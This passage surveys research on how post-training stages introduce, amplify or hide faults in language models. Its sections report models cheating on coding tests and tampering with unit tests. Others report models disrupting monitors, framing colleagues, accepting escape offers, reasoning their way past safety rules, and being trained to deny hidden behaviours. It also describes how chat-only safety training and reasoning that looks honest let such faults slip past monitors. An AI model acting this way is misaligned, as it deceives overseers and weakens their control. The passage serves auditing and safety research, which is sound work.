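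In a unified run, developers can save the weights as often as they like and record which examples the model saw between snapshots. This gives more precise timing than three checkpoints do, but there are no stage boundaries to separate the effects of different kinds of data. If sycophancy rises by 5 points between two snapshots while the model trains on a mixture of demonstrations, preference pairs and mathematics problems, the log doesn't show which kind caused the rise. To find out, developers would have to repeat that part of the run with one kind left out. A unified run also has no last stage to mask the effects of earlier ones, although the same data could have that effect from within the mixture.

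The published measurements come from staged pipelines. They can show whether boundaries help inspectors, but not how a unified run would have compared.

### Summaries that contradict their source

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models accurately report documents they disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair share a template and differ only in the claim. The confirming version states a claim the model accepts, and the opposing version states the contrary. For example, one might report that a vaccine is safe and the other that it is dangerous. A faithful summary reports the claim as written and may add a separate note that the claim is false.

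Their measure, the FaithGap, is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{confirming}) - P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{opposing})$$

A model that faithfully summarises 98% of confirming documents and 70% of opposing ones has a FaithGap of 28 percentage points. The gap would stay small for a model that is bad at summarising in general, because it would do badly on both versions.

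| Model | FaithGap after SFT | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 |

RLVR did little to close the gap, which ended at 23.2 points for Tülu 3 8B and 31.4 for the 70B model. The gap was close to zero on contested moral and political questions, where models have no firm belief.

The kind of failure changed too. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, Tülu 3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of opposing documents after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. In a silent inversion, the summary states the opposite of the source and gives no sign of the change. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible, which would be a clear case of masking. Their counts don't fit this well, because hedged summaries rose from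 2.3% to 4.9% on safety topics and stayed at about 3.5% across all topics. After SFT the model had also summarised 90.9% of the opposing safety documents faithfully, so there was little for DPO to mask. DPO seems to have added a new fault rather than masked an old one, and readers can catch it only by comparing the summary with the source.

In a controlled experiment, SFT accounted for more of the harm than the jump from 4.2 to 31.2 suggests. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3's data themselves, once with the safety examples and once without.

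| Training data | FaithGap after SFT | Added by DPO | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.7 | 12.1 | 21.8 |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 | 11.5 | 20.2 |

SFT produced over 40% of the final gap in both runs. Leaving out the safety examples hardly changed the total gap, because after DPO the model trained without them was 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics but slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical ones. Its average safety score was 48.4, compared with 80.1 for the model trained with them.

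The researchers then rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the chosen responses were faithful summaries of opposing documents, and reran only DPO. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7, close to the 9.7 measured after SFT. The new pairs apparently stopped DPO from widening the gap but did not undo SFT's part in it. This kind of repair takes less compute when the stages are separate, because SFT does not have to be repeated.

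This doesn't prove that DPO itself causes the fault, because another method might learn the same thing from the same preferences. Nor do the preferences simply favour unfaithful summaries. Tülu 3's reward model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on subjective ones, so it favoured faithful responses least where the fault was worst. A second way of pairing the responses gave a conflicting result.

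Silent inversion may also depend on the formal style of the documents. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they misreported 37% to 46% of the posts under a plain instruction. But they mostly hedged, and produced only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses, some of which they wrote after reasoning first.

Asking models to reason before summarising did not reliably expose the problem. It widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points, and when GPT-4o failed, it usually reasoned about structure and style without mentioning that it was changing the claim. Standard faithfulness tests would have missed the problem at every checkpoint because they use documents that models are unlikely to dispute.

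### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Another fault, sycophancy, increased at the DPO stage of OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it back to the models that wrote the training data. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate, which is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, was 12% for OLMo-3-7B after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RLVR.

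OLMo 3's preference dataset, Dolci, combines 125,000 pairs from each of two sources with 10,000 longer conversations. For one source, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The other source uses delta learning, in which a strong model (Qwen3-32B) writes every chosen response, a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected one, and nobody judges the individual pairs. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each source alone. The GPT-judged pairs raised its sycophancy rate to 21%, and the delta-learning pairs raised it well above the official DPO checkpoint's rate.

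Next they kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%, from 35% in the paper's text or 38.1% in its detailed results. Swapping the labels is not a usable remedy, because the student also learned the small model's other behaviours. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no recognisable choice.

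Based on the pairs themselves, one would expect training on Dolci to reduce sycophancy, if it had any effect. Only 4% of Dolci conversations have more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 examples in which a user corrects the model on a fact. In those, both responses comply with the correction and the chosen one is better written. An AI judge classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's view. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

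Filtering also had little effect, even when the researchers ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the internal change that accompanied sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of them. Training on the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach sycophancy raised the rate less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. The total number of pairs mattered much more. Random subsets of the delta-learning data gave rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000. The effect appears to come from small contributions across the whole dataset.

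### Predicting the student from its teachers

The DPO loss suggests how such a signal could work. Let teacher $C$ write every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given two responses from a pair, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds equal $e^{\,r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$, so the reward that best explains the labels is

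$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

DPO therefore teaches the student to do more of whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. Blank and colleagues approximate this for sycophancy with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' own sycophancy rates. The step is a rough one, since the pairs contain almost no conversations in which a user pushes back. But with 15 pairs of teachers from three model families, the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Some of the results, all starting from an SFT checkpoint with a rate of 12.5%, were:

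| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

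The contrast between the teachers mattered more than how sycophantic the chosen teacher was. OLMo-2-7B gave way in 46% of cases and Qwen3-32B in only 14%, yet Qwen3-32B's student gave way much more often than OLMo-2-7B's. Qwen3-32B's student also became far more sycophantic than either of its teachers. Ordinary imitation would not be expected to do this, and SFT on Dolci's chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%. Six other methods that train on a contrast between two responses all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

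The log-ratio is an imperfect predictor. The two Llama teachers were almost equally sycophantic, but their student's rate still rose by more than 9 points. Larger models in the study were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the log-ratio may partly reflect a difference in ability. The OLMo-2 teachers help separate the two because the smaller model is more sycophantic. Their student's rate followed sycophancy rather than size, but this is only one pair of models.

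The preference pairs here lack a record of which model wrote each response. The text of a response does not show how the model that wrote it behaves in other conversations, and the DPO loss does not use that model's identity. With such a record, a developer could test two teachers on 1,000 questions instead of searching 260,000 pairs for examples they don't contain. Blank and colleagues could not calculate the log-ratio for Tülu 3's preference data because the dataset does not specify which model wrote each response.

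Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that even plain imitation can pass on a teacher's leanings through unrelated data. They trained Llama models to favour one social group's answers to opinion surveys, then had these models answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained on those answers came to lean towards the same group's answers in every combination the researchers tried.

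The stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on how the test is worded. Blank and colleagues tried six more challenges that suggest a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" OLMo-3-7B gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% at the final checkpoint. A tester who used only these challenges would have concluded that DPO had no effect on sycophancy.

### Values that settle during SFT

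Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about preference training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with one of three preference methods. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o rate each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They saved snapshots during and at the end of each stage, so they could measure how far and how soon a stance moved.

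SFT moved stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

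Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed stances much less. With DPO on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO, the RL algorithm in the classic pipeline, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal for all three methods, which slightly understates the PPO and SimPO results.

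They attribute this to the datasets, whose chosen and rejected responses take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test the explanation, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was chosen, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 0.53. When the opposed response was chosen, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO barely changed the model's stance in either direction, probably because its penalty held the model close to the SFT checkpoint. A weaker penalty allowed more drift.

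### The order of the stages

Liu and colleagues varied the order of training as well as the data. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples. Three base models then went through SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement score is

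$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A model that mirrors a 70:30 training set would score 0.7. When answering directly, models trained in every order exaggerated the majority, scoring further from 0.5 than the data. The exaggeration was weaker when GRPO came last, and weakest with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Swapping the last two stages made the exaggeration strong again. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that nearly all its sampled answers agree, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. If so, the last stage's weak effect is due as much to the stage before it as to its own data.

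They also tried to remove a leaning from models that had one. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data returned Llama-3.1-8B to about 0.5 from any starting point. DPO on balanced data barely moved it, and removing a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing examples. With some sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance. Bhatia and colleagues also found that SFT sets a stance and DPO tends to keep it.

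A model's final score did not show how stable its political leaning was. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that switched to Republican under two kinds of pressure, for Llama models that all leaned Democratic after three stages.

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt orders the opposing answer | Further training on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
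| Republican | 6% | 83% |

Further training reversed the Democratic leaning of models that had started out Republican far more often than that of models that had leaned Democratic from the start. Yet the models that had started out Republican resisted prompts best, so a tester who only talked to them would have thought their leaning secure. This is good evidence, though from one base model and one political divide, that an earlier preference can persist undetected and that inspectors can learn something from a record of earlier checkpoints that they can't learn from the final model.

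### Why the studies disagree

The conflict comes mostly from differences in data. Tülu 3 used the same three stages as OLMo 3, but sycophancy in its official 8B checkpoints falls from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. Its preference pairs contained responses from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4o. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. With these responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%, and training on Dolci instead raised it to 28.6%. DPO can raise or lower sycophancy in the same model, depending on which models generated the responses.

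The same reasoning explains most of the difference from the results of Bhatia and colleagues, whose standard datasets do not pair one fixed teacher's responses with another's. But their explanation, that the chosen and rejected responses express similar values, needs qualifying, because Dolci's chosen and rejected responses also showed similar levels of agreement with users, and sycophancy still rose. A behaviour can change even when the responses show no visible contrast in it, because small differences that no reader would connect with the behaviour can add up if one side of every pair comes from the same model.

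The studies also measure different behaviours, and one stage can improve some while making others worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Tülu 3 8B checkpoints on 22,267 factual questions, a third measurement of the same models. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

| Tülu 3 8B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
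|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | – | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| FaithGap (points) | – | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |

DPO reduced sycophancy in these checkpoints, while the FaithGap quadrupled. RLVR slightly improved both, but confident errors rose again. Part of that rise reflects a general increase in confidence, because confident correct answers also became more common. But the share of confident answers that were wrong still grew, from 4% in the base model to 13% in the final checkpoint.

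Comparing checkpoints can mislead when a stage changes the form of the answers. In Zephyr, a series of models built on Mistral-7B, confident errors (wrong answers whose average word probability was above a cutoff) fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had begun to answer in full sentences, whose less predictable words brought the average below the cutoff. When the cutoff was lowered to 80%, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The apparent improvement after SFT came from the measure, and it made DPO's contribution to confident errors look larger than it was.

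Huang and colleagues also provide evidence that post-training can remove a warning sign of wrong answers. A base model that hasn't learned the answer to a question tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly. This disagreement separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.78 in base models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In instruction-tuned models the score fell to 0.51. When the researchers sampled again, those models repeated about two thirds of their confident errors identically. These comparisons are between base and final models, so they don't show which stage caused the drop. An inspector with access to the base model could still have used variation in its answers to detect some errors that the final model repeats consistently.

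### Auditing preference data before training

Developers might look for faults in the data before they train. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes such an audit of Dolci. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of content. The researchers ran an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B over the chosen and rejected responses and grouped features that tend to occur together. They then ranked the groups by how much more often they appeared in one set of responses than in the other. Each large difference is a prediction about what DPO will teach the model.

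After running DPO, the researchers compared the audit's predictions with the model's new responses. Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, probably because many of those prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the figures do not show how well the audit predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

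The audit's clearest success was predicting a safety fault. It indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with some harmful requests, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused such requests less often after DPO than before. The audit also correctly predicted four narrower changes. The model became more flattering towards users with speculative physics theories, more likely to write questionable fan fiction, and better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. It also added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links were invented.

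The researchers could not always prevent a fault they knew about. They tried to counter unwanted lessons by filtering the data or by penalising a feature's score $s$ in the reward, using $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the chosen strength of the penalty. The second method restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently. Of the four narrower behaviours, they could reliably reduce only the invented links. After they filtered out the questionable fan fiction, DPO still strengthened that behaviour, and they then found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data. DPO seems to have amplified something that SFT had already taught, so the checkpoint where the behaviour grew did not reliably indicate its source.

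The audit's most important miss was sycophancy. It found little sign of sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics questions, and the model's scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed with DPO. Blank and colleagues found a large increase from the same dataset, including in Tülu 3's SFT model, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference probably lies in the tests, since Blank and colleagues measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. An audit that looks for features in the text will find little if the pairs contain no such exchanges, so testing the teachers would have been a better guide.

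### Comparing the insides of two checkpoints

Checkpoints also let researchers compare a model's internal activity before and after a stage. The filter that Blank and colleagues applied to Dolci averages the DPO checkpoint's internal activity as it answers the test questions and subtracts the average for the SFT checkpoint, which gives a direction that represents the change. It also calculates the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, and flags pairs whose difference points in the same direction as possible causes. The method's developers had used it to select 30,000 pairs for deletion, which removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour, in which a distracting instruction leads the model to comply with a harmful request. Deleting twice as many pairs did little to reduce sycophancy, so knowing how the model's activity had changed did not identify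 a set of examples that could be removed to correct it.

Zahraei and colleagues took summaries written by the final OLMo 3 7B model and measured the probability each earlier checkpoint assigned to them. On average, every checkpoint assigned higher probability to faithful summaries than to unfaithful ones. This gap shrank sharply at DPO on safety topics, but not on others, and recovered only partly during RLVR. Because the texts stayed the same, a change in writing style could not distort this result as it distorted the count of confident errors.

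Looking inside a model worked less well for confident errors. Huang and colleagues tracked the leading candidate for the next token through the layers of Mistral-7B. For both right and wrong answers, the model settled on a token only in the last 15% of its layers, and that token's lead over the second most likely one grew in the same way. They found no early sign that an answer was false, and probes trained on the middle layers did not recover the correct answer.

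Reusing a probe from an earlier checkpoint raises another problem, because training can change the representation that the probe reads. *Anatomy of Post-Training* identified a direction in the SFT model that controlled how readily it refused requests. Some of the models then went through DPO with this direction artificially strengthened, and afterwards they responded to it less. Recomputing the direction from the new checkpoint recovered only part of its effect. A weak reading from an old probe may therefore mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the model now represents it differently.

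## Tests of whether a later stage hides a known fault

When a fault appears to shrink from one checkpoint to the next, the later stage may have removed it or only masked it. Researchers can more easily tell which happened if they know in advance what the fault is and when it appears, so they create a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted fault. They confirm that tests reveal the fault, train the model further in a way that developers might, and run the tests again. Some of the tests resemble the situation in which the model learned the fault, and others do not.

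With $m(\theta)$ again standing for the rate of misbehaviour on a test, the share of the fault that remains is

$$\rho = \frac{m(\theta_{\text{after}})}{m(\theta_{\text{before}})}$$

If a model sabotages 40% of its tasks before the extra training and 28% afterwards, $\rho$ is 0.7. Training that removes the fault should bring $\rho$ close to zero on every test. If $\rho$ is near zero on the usual tests but high on others, the training has masked the fault.

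### Safety training that worked only in chat

The most realistic experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught their model some ways to cheat on coding tasks, let RL reward the cheating, and measured what else changed. They did not train the model to be broadly misaligned.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a training sequence that Anthropic used and that they later repeated at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic further trained a pre-trained model on synthetic documents that described cheats, such as ending a program with a success code before any test has run. After a short round of SFT on coding transcripts, the model went through RL in coding environments from Anthropic's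 production training, where the cheats worked. In another version, a prompt described the cheats instead of synthetic documents.

The researchers then ran six tests for misalignment in other situations. They asked the model ordinary questions and questions about its goals. They also gave it chances to disrupt a monitoring system, frame a colleague, or accept an offer to escape its developer's control, and tested it in realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Models that had learned to cheat also misbehaved on tests unrelated to cheating.

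Anthropic then gave these models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. Anthropic called this context-dependent misalignment. Anyone who tested these models only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

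Poor coverage is a likely reason, since a chat prompt gives a model little opportunity to sabotage a coding project. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists more diverse safety training among successful mitigations, which fits this explanation. It also lists inoculation prompting, which worked during RL. But when the researchers instead added permission to cheat to finished transcripts and used those for SFT, the model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tests.

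Eshuijs and colleagues also point out that Anthropic used closed models and published few training details, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

### A partial reproduction on open models

Golechha and colleagues trained two OLMo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competition programming problems that allowed three of the same cheats. When a prompt described the cheats and prohibited them, all four models still learned to use them. When the models' only information about the cheats came from training on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, only the OLMo models learned to cheat.

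The models cheated consistently but did not consistently show broader misalignment. The table shows how often models misbehaved on four tests after RL. The rows for prompts show runs that were among the most misaligned of many.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Ordinary questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18% |
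| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65% |
| OLMo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| OLMo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25% |
| OLMo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Among the models that learned from documents, OLMo 32B was clearly more misaligned than a control trained with the cheats disabled. The evidence for OLMo 7B is weaker because its control also became somewhat misaligned. Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from grading, because Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader after finding that the original ones counted garbled or evasive answers from open models as misaligned.

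The reproduction stopped after the RL that rewarded cheating, so it did not test whether later safety training hides misalignment. The OLMo models gave few misaligned answers to ordinary questions but often framed a colleague in agentic tests. A gap between chat and agentic results can therefore exist before any safety training, and only a comparison with an earlier checkpoint can show that a later stage caused the gap.

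In the reproduction, models trained by RL with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, so a developer who monitored it would have missed much of the cheating. These models were also less misaligned on the other tests. Golechha and colleagues saw this pattern in only a few runs and do not claim that the penalty caused it.

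### Whether the document stage matters

Anthropic found that training on the documents did not by itself make its model more misaligned. In the reproduction, this training made OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before RL had rewarded any cheating. Without a checkpoint between the two stages, the researchers could have attributed all of OLMo 32B's misalignment to RL.

RL can also teach cheating without any documents. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned during RL to tamper with unit tests about 80% of the time. This model and a control that hardly ever cheated both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the tampering model was more likely to give confident answers that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B also learned a wide range of cheats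 through RL alone. They scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before the training.

Documents are not necessary for broad misalignment, because Anthropic also found it when a prompt described the cheats. But both methods describe cheating to the model, which may lead it to see cheating as a sign of bad character. A model that finds a trick by trial and error may learn only the trick. This explanation is untested, and the studies also differ in their models, cheats and tests. A clean comparison would train one copy of a model on documents about cheating and a second copy on unrelated documents, then put both through identical RL. It would be hard to run, because the second copy might never discover the cheats.

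Training documents about AI can affect a model's behaviour even after later stages, but not always in the expected direction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them with questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rate was 9% for this model and 34% for the baseline. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training that model was less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding documents about misaligned AI in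 other ways did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

### Good data after bad data, or mixed with it

Dubiński and colleagues tried to counteract the insecure-code data that makes GPT-4o misaligned. They compared mixing in ordinary helpful chat examples with training on those examples afterwards. They then asked the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a cue that resembles the insecure-code data.

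| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |

All three models passed the standard test, but only those trained on mixed data kept a strong hidden fault. Later training on good examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, even with the cue, and what remained was concentrated in two of the eight questions. This suggests that merging good and bad data into one run can hide a fault more thoroughly than a separate later stage does, although the comparison is not controlled because the amounts of data differed. Staged training also produces an intermediate checkpoint, after the insecure code and before the chat data, where the standard questions reveal the fault.

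The cue can be hard to guess without seeing the data. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. Developers also cannot rule out such effects by checking each dataset or stage on its own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data with little effect alone can become harmful in combination with other data.

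OpenAI's researchers tried a similar repair on a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. They trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice, in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But after the health advice, the internal pattern they call the toxic persona did not return to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health data seem to have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the original fault in place. On a wider set of tests, some other bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

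The internal signal also changed before the misalignment test detected a problem. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the test score was still zero. The test detected a problem only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

An inspector might find such a signal without knowing what misbehaviour to look for. The researchers ran the training examples through the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it, then ranked 2.1 million internal features by how much their activity had increased. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th. This method needs a checkpoint from each side of the stage, so clear stage boundaries help. But the fine-tuning here was brief and narrow, and a full post-training stage changes far more of the model, which could make the relevant feature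 harder to spot.

How often developers need to save checkpoints depends on the training method. In OpenAI's runs, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under SFT than under RL, so a brief SFT stage could introduce a fault between two widely spaced checkpoints.

### Safety training before the fault

Safety training can also come before the harmful training. In OpenAI's RL experiments, when a grader rewarded bad advice, models without earlier safety training became much more misaligned than models with it. Earlier safety training made no meaningful difference under SFT. A likely reason is that a safety-trained model rarely writes harmful answers for RL to reinforce, whereas SFT supplies them.

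This protection can fail if RL continues for long enough. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written set of rules, using documents, SFT and RL. They then used more RL to reward harmful answers, but only when the request was disguised as a mathematics problem. Without the rules training, the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, compared with 60% at the same step for the model with rules training. By step 120 the rates were about equal. In the model without rules training, harmful answers to undisguised requests barely increased, so a standard safety test would have missed most of the change.

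The rules training also changed the reasoning behind harmful answers. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with rules training, compared with 34% from the model without it, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a prison knife is "just a small weapon". After a separate round of RL that rewarded cheating on code, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with rules training. An earlier stage can therefore make a later fault harder to detect.

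Some of the earlier training survived, as the models with rules training still cheated less than the others on short writing tasks after learning to cheat on code. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Most of the gain from safety training lasted through later training for helpfulness, which does not directly reward rule-breaking. Training for helpfulness first and safety second gave much the same result as safety training alone. The two studies are compatible if the survival of earlier training depends mainly on how directly the later reward conflicts with it.

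Testing a model before RL may not reveal how it will respond to a bad incentive. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded the models for encouraging them to do harmful things. Most safety benchmark scores from before RL did not predict how much the models would exploit these users. The main exception was sycophancy scores, which were predictive when the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. Larger models learned harmful behaviour less than smaller ones when they played a therapist, but more when they gave general advice.

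### Blind audits

In all these experiments, the testers knew what they had planted. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Marks and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which require access to the model's internal activity, and traced the behaviour to the training data. The researchers also introduced a method that relies only on the model's behaviour. They had the model write the user's next message, in which it may reveal what it has learned to conceal when answering as the assistant.

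One exercise with a single model cannot show how much each kind of access helps. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. In a further stage, they trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. The models still showed their behaviours but admitted to them much less often, so this stage hid the faults without removing them.

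An AI investigator then had ten guesses to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with a tool that had the model continue many plain-text openings outside the chat format. With this tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, even after the training against confession. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when the concealment stage had explicitly penalised confessions. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped modestly on some document-trained models and little on the rest.

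None of the investigator's 13 sets of tools included the training data or an earlier checkpoint, so the benchmark measures how well an auditor can do with only the final model. Giving some auditors the checkpoints from before and after the concealment stage would directly test whether staged training helps detection.

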